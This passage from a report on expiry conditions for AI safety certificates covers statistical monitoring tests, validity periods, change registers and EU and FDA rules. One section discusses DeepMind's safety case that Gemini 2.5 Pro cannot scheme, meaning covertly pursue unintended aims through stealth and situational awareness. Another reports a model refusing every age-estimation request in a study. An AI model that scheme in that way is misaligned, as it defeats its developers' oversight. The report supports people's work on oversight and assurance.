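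The controller also requires positive evidence of safety. It requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper bound $U_t$ on the error rate, which Lamaakal and colleagues call a risk certificate. The model keeps answering while $U_t$ is within the limit $\tau$. If $U_t$ exceeds $\tau$, the controller sends inputs to a fallback such as human review and schedules a rollback or retraining. A shortage of labels widens the bound and stops the model, whereas a monitor that acts only on evidence of harm would not raise an alarm.

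The tests used tissue images from different hospitals, pictures in different styles such as sketches and paintings, and a synthetic stream. The limit was a 20% error rate, and labels arrived 50 steps late. The table gives the number of safety violations, with total cost in brackets.

| Data | Alarms only | Controller without certificate | Controller with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 46 (3.2) | 7 (18.7) | 0 (24.6) |
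| Picture styles | 63 (4.1) | 11 (22.5) | 1 (29.8) |
| Synthetic | 52 (2.6) | 8 (16.8) | 0 (21.2) |

The certificate removed nearly all the remaining violations but raised the cost by about 30%. However, the published figures are inconsistent. Lamaakal and colleagues define a violation as a time step with an error rate above the limit, and recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the rate is back within the limit. On the tissue images, they report no violations for the full controller but a recovery time of 62 steps, which should be zero if the rate never exceeded the limit. The ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the counts.

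The error rate also leaves out any inputs on which the controller let the model abstain. A system could therefore avoid violations by abstaining on most inputs, and the main results do not show how often it abstained. The paper describes the certificate as a bound on current risk, but the algorithm's window of labelled data ends 50 steps in the past because newer labels have not arrived.

The bound would also be impractical for the chat assistant. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of rare failures. To certify a 0.3% limit after measuring 0.2%, the company would need about 19 million labels in the first week. A single test designed for rare events would need roughly 9,000.

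### When one failure makes the next more likely

Most simple tests assume conversations are independent, but failures often come in bursts. A user who finds a working jailbreak may use it twenty times and share it with friends. Twenty such failures provide less information about the overall failure rate than twenty unrelated ones.

Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, deal with this by changing the quantity they certify. Just before each decision, there is some chance of failure given everything that has happened so far. They average these chances over the record:

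$$R_{\text{pred},N} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[L_n \mid \mathcal F_{n-1}\big]$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on decision $n$, and $\mathcal F_{n-1}$ is the information available before its outcome. During a burst, the chance of failure is higher, and the average includes that. What remains is the difference between each outcome and its chance beforehand, which averages zero even when the outcomes depend on each other. For losses between 0 and 1, this gives a test of the hypothesis that the risk is above $\alpha$:

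$$p = \exp\!\big(-2N(\alpha - \hat R_N)_+^2\big)$$

where $\hat R_N$ is the measured failure rate. A small $p$ certifies that the risk was within the limit. With 100,000 conversations, a measured rate of 0.2% and a limit of 0.3%, $p$ is 0.82, which certifies nothing. Xu and Lu's second test adapts to the actual variance, and in this example the measured rate is about seven standard errors below the limit. That test is valid only as the record becomes long, and it needs accurate estimates of the chance of failure before each decision.

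StreamLTT can test many settings at once, such as different thresholds for a filter, and corrects for the number of tests. Xu and Lu tried it on seven forecasting datasets covering energy, traffic and weather, with seven kinds of error. They allowed a 10% chance of certifying at least one unsafe setting, and with the second test this happened in 9.0% of repetitions. The risk of the riskiest setting it certified was on average 0.9 percentage points below the limit, compared with 3.0 for the usual test for independent data.

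The StreamLTT paper attributes most of the gain to its new definition of risk, but that definition does not appear in the calculation of $p$. One of the older tests in the comparison uses a tighter form of the inequality behind StreamLTT's first test, so on the same data it should certify at least as many settings. It did much worse, so some other difference in the experiments must account for the result, and the size of the gain is doubtful. The logic of the test is still sound, and it suits a review on a date fixed in advance, but a company that recalculated $p$ every week and stopped at the first good result would be peeking again.

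### Past, current and future risk

An alarm and a certificate of safety support different conclusions, and most of them concern the past:

| Method | Result | What it establishes, within its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas; Zhang and colleagues | Alarm | The average since release has exceeded the limit |
| Timans and colleagues | Alarm | The rate exceeded the limit at some time since monitoring began |
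| Lamaakal and colleagues | Pass | The error rate was within the limit in the latest window with labels |
| Xu and Lu | Pass | The average risk over the observed record was within the limit |

Either kind of alarm ends the company's certificate, which set a limit of 0.3% for every week. If the average since release is above 0.3%, at least one week must have exceeded the limit. The alarm could be false, but the company accepted a 5% chance of that in advance, and it needs new evidence before it can reissue the certificate.

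The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. The failure rate may be low, or the monitor may not yet have enough labels to detect a high one. Even a pass covers only the period the data came from. Timans and colleagues note that a pass also holds for the future if the distribution never changes, but a company that expected no change would have little reason to monitor.

To extend the certificate, the company has to assume a limit on change. Suppose its upper bound on the rate is $U$ in the latest week with labels, those labels are $d$ weeks old, and the rate moves by at most $\Delta$ a week. The rate then stays within the limit $c$ for another

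$$h = \frac{c - U}{\Delta} - d$$

weeks. With an upper bound of 0.25%, labels two weeks old and drift of at most 0.01 points a week, the company can extend its 0.3% certificate by three weeks. If a new jailbreak could raise the rate by 0.05 points in a week, the same evidence is already a week out of date.

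## Deciding when a certificate expires

A certificate can expire on a date or because of an event, such as a new version of the model, a new tool, broader permissions or a new group of users. The chat assistant's certificate needs both kinds of condition. It needs a date because users' habits can shift for months without any event that the company would notice, and it needs event conditions because a new system prompt can make a test result irrelevant overnight.

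### Setting the date from the forecast

The issuer extends the forecast until the upper end of its interval first reaches the limit, and the certificate covers the time before that. In the monthly example, the line's one-sided 95% upper bound is 25.2 in month 9, so with a limit of 25 the company can't certify even one month. With a limit of 30, the certificate could run to the end of month 11, because the bound is 28.9 in that month and 30.8 in the next. The forecast itself stays below 30 through month 12, but a company that relied on it alone would be certifying that month with about a 19% chance of a breach.

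Each of these bounds allows a 5% chance of error in one particular month. If the certificate guarantees that every month from 9 to 11 will be within the limit, the 5% must be shared across all three months. Splitting it equally raises the bound for month 11 to 29.5, which is still under the limit of 30.

Some forecasts never produce an expiry date. For example, the interval that ignores time order has an upper bound of 24.7 in every future month, so with a limit of 25 the certificate would never expire. An issuer therefore also needs a maximum term. A reasonable choice is the longest horizon at which the company has backtested its forecasts, which is three months here.

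For the chat assistant, the company used an assumed limit on drift instead of a trend, which allowed it to extend the certificate by three weeks. If the labels arrived a week sooner, the certificate would last a week longer. With about six times as many labels, the upper bound on the latest failure rate would fall from 0.25% to about 0.22%, and the certificate would last six weeks.

### The cost of renewing too often or too late

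Each renewal takes labels and staff time, while a late one can leave people using a system that has been over its limit for weeks. A simple model from maintenance engineering balances the two. Suppose a renewal costs $K$, breaches begin at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a week, each week of undetected breach costs $H$, and the company renews every $T$ weeks. If only the renewal test can reveal a breach, and breaches are rare, each one goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ weeks on average. The weekly cost is then roughly

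$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda H T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda H}}$$

In an invented example, a renewal costs 20,000 dollars, a breach occurs once every 50 weeks, and each week of breach causes 50,000 dollars of harm. The total cost is lowest, at about 6,300 dollars a week, when the company renews every 6.3 weeks. Renewing every week would cost about 20,500 dollars a week, and renewing every 20 weeks about 11,000. A live monitor that catches most breaches within a week or two lowers the cost of waiting, so the company could renew less often.

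A certificate cannot last longer than its evidence supports. If the evidence supports three weeks and the cheapest interval between tests is six, the company has to pay for more frequent tests or extra labels, or accept a higher limit.

Frequent testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is just above the limit, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. A company that retests with new samples after each failure then has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The issuer can prevent this by requiring a change to the system before any retest, or by limiting the total chance of a wrong pass across all attempts to 5%.

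### Validity periods in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that severe harm from scheming would require both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not meet this requirement.

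*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a case's period of validity and the reasons for it. The review team's main worry is that the developer is working to remove the inability the argument rests on. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind has a commercial reason to improve them. The team therefore wants the case to include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The request seems fair, since a developer knows more about this kind of change than about what its users will do next.

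The reviewers also describe a rule in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's summary of the model's tests and limits. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. This is a forecast, and whether the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is large enough depends on how fast capabilities are doubling.

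An event can void a safety case only if the case clearly defines what it covers. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It is therefore unclear whether giving the model to another department, or adding long-term memory, would take it outside the case.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use both a date and events to limit a claim in a case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants to use Gemini 2.5 as a coding agent. The claim lasts three months and applies to one combination of model version, scaffold (the software around the model) and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code changes, not merge them into RobotCorp's products, until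 RobotCorp reruns the evaluation. The chat assistant's operator could do something similar by switching off a new tool until someone has tested it.

Three months is little time for a thorough outside review. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. At that pace, a review that began the day RobotCorp made its claim would finish as the claim expired. A short validity period is practical only if reviewers examine the method once and then check just the new results at each renewal.

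### Matching the response to the change

A full rerun after every change would be a heavy burden for an operator who edits the system prompt every week. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that confines the work to the evidence a change affects. Each entry records a claim, the test behind it, the exact configuration tested, the date of the evidence, a date for review and, if needed, a hard expiry date. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends and how much each one matters. The response to a change then follows from a table:

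| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing authorization until a set deadline, but it cannot justify giving the system more authority. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, and the person who authorized the system has to reconsider that decision.

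Srivastava gives the example of an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds, for which the company has four pieces of evidence on file. After a major change of model, the test of whether the server blocks oversized refunds is invalid, and the company must also rerun its test of access to customers' accounts. The monitoring drill needs only a review, and the test of how fast staff detect a problem is unaffected because it does not depend on the model.

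The register also limits how long an authorization can last, from 90 days for the highest monitoring tier to 365 days for the two lowest. No authorization can outlast the hard expiry date of evidence it depends on. The chat assistant's 20 weeks (140 days) would be too long for the highest tier but within the next tier's 180-day limit. Srivastava presents these periods and the table as illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether they work.

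Many patches can add up to a large change, which Srivastava acknowledges the register does not model. A single small edit can also have a large effect. An operator might well classify a new line in a system prompt as a patch, which requires no action unless the prompt is critical to the evidence. Yet one of the three changes that made Claude Code worse was a new system prompt line limiting the length of replies.

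### Changes that nobody announces

A register also doesn't help with a component that nobody listed. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) came across one in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, while testing whether AI models can judge a child's age from a recording. One version of the software library that sent recordings to Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded them twice, so the model received unreadable text. It still returned plausible-looking ages, averaging 36.8 for children whose real average was 7.4. With a newer version of the library, the model's estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. Srivastava's list of components includes models, prompts, tools and data, but not the libraries that connect them.

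During the same study, in May 2026, OpenAI retired one of the models under test, GPT-4o Audio Preview, and replaced it with gpt-audio. The old model had answered nearly every question about one set of classroom recordings. On 30-second clips, it wrongly judged a child to be over 13 in 2.5% of its answers. It had already refused most questions about a second set of shorter recordings. Stewart and colleagues ran the new model only on the second set, where it refused all 924 requests to judge whether a child was over 13 and all 924 about whether a child was over 18. It never gave an age. Its replies often included a request for the recording that had just been sent, and the researchers could not rule out that the audio had failed to reach it.

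A company that had certified its age check on the old model could not apply the result to the new model. The check's error rate would depend entirely on what the product does when the model refuses. If the product treats the user as a child, no child gets through, and if it treats the user as an adult, every child does.

According to Stewart and colleagues, ordinary monitoring would not have detected the replacement from the status codes or output format. The two models had different identifiers, so a company that recorded the identifier could have spotted this replacement. The name that DeepSeek's customers called stayed the same through ten releases, so they could not have detected a change from the name.

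Stewart and colleagues recommend stating the exact service and test date in any compliance claim, and repeating the test on a schedule. A small daily check could cover the time between full tests. On the second set, the old model refused to estimate an age 81% of the time. If its refusals were independent, it would have refused twenty clips in a row only about 1.5% of the time, so a daily check of twenty clips that produced no age estimates would be good evidence that something had changed.

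### What the rules require now

For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* text, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, but does not require a forecast. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

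Two other articles require repeat assessments, at least in their wording before the 2026 amendments. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of software architecture or intended purpose as examples. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

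The European Commission's *Article 44* text limits certificates from notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products under EU law, to four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products. Extending a certificate requires a reassessment. These certificates cover compliance with the EU AI Act's requirements, which may change more slowly than a failure rate. Four years would be far too long for a claim about a failure rate. The certificates are also uncommon, because outside biometrics the providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves and so hold no certificate.

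The EU code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. It is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the law in other ways. The strictest part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns the most advanced models, and the chairs who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet those obligations. It contains all three kinds of demand:

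- **A forecast.** Developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they explain their assumptions and uncertainty.
- **Repeat tests.** Developers run lighter tests at trigger points of their choosing, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a wider release. For their most capable models, they also update a full risk report at least every six months.
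- **Monitoring.** Developers gather information after release about what the model can do, how it behaves and what effects it has.

The forecast is about future models, so it would not tell a customer how often the current model will fail in June. The code comes closer to a certificate where it requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or if the model or its use changes materially, the developer must update the report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete the update before release. For other causes, such as a new attack, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time".

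The six-month rule also has a gap, because a developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and means of acting have not changed. The chat assistant would qualify, even though its failure rate went over the limit because people were using it for different things. Only the trigger for a material change in use would cover this case, and only if the developer monitors how people use the assistant.

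In the United States, the FDA lets makers of medical AI set out future updates in a predetermined change control plan. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the manufacturer defines in advance which changes the algorithm may undergo and which performance specifications trigger a new submission. Such a plan is a forecast of the manufacturer's own changes to the algorithm and a rule for when new evidence is due. It does not forecast how an unchanged algorithm will perform if the patients change.

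Banks have less guidance to follow. Srivastava notes that when US regulators replaced their guidance on bank models in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI.

The EU code requires each signatory to have a safety framework that describes and justifies its trigger points. The signatory must assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. DeepMind's rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro combines a fixed testing interval with a safety margin, but it comes from an older model's card and may not match DeepMind's current practice.

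| Rule | What it demands | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring | Throughout the system's life |
| AI Act, Article 43 | Repeat assessment | After a substantial modification |
| AI Act, Article 44 | Repeat assessment | Before extending a certificate, at most every four or five years |
| EU code of practice | Forecast of when future models reach a higher risk tier | In the developer's framework |
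| EU code of practice | Repeat assessment | Every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions, and after material changes |
| EU code of practice | Monitoring | After release |
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes and performance specifications, with a new submission if needed | Set in advance |
| DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Repeat test, with a forecast built into the margin | At regular intervals |

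None of these rules requires a developer to forecast a released system's failure rate over a stated period and attach a probability to that forecast. A company that wants to certify such a forecast has to choose its own expiry conditions.

### Fixed schedules and event triggers

Past cases of drift show why a schedule is necessary. No event marked the shift in Australian ChatGPT use towards personal topics, and the jailbreak detector's miss rate rose over nine months while the detector stayed the same. A certificate with only event triggers could have stayed in force throughout. A schedule also works when a provider does not disclose a change, and it does not depend on anyone judging whether a change was material. The EU code leaves that judgment to the developer, who may have an interest in deciding that the change was not material.

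Triggers lead to faster retesting than a fixed schedule does. If a company tests every six months, a change at a random time goes untested for three months on average. The share of patients setting off sepsis alerts more than doubled in much less time than that. A hospital that had listed the cancellation of elective surgery as a trigger could have reviewed the alerts that same week. Triggers can also save money, because a company that retests promptly after important changes can run full tests less often.

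But the person who knows about an event may not know that it matters. At the Mayo Clinic, staff changed the text description on a type of scan, and a radiology algorithm stopped receiving images. A list of triggers would have helped only if those staff had known that an algorithm depended on the description.

The strongest arrangement uses both, with the certificate ending at whichever comes first. Srivastava's register works this way, and Zietsman argues that documents governing AI systems should use the same combination. Zietsman takes the idea from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if nothing relevant has changed. If its operating environment changes, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must requalify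 it, but an analysis of the change can limit how much work is repeated.

For the chat assistant, with evidence that supports three more weeks from 1 June, the company could write:

> This certificate ends on 22 June. It ends earlier if we change the model, system prompt, tools, filters or content policy, if we open the service to a new group of users, if our monitor raises an alarm, or if we learn of a new jailbreak that works on the assistant. After any of these events, nobody may rely on the certificate until an independent reviewer confirms that the evidence still applies or we repeat the test.

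The last sentence puts the burden of proof on the company, as the aviation standard does on the applicant. Without that sentence, the company could keep using the certificate while its staff debated whether a change was large enough to matter.
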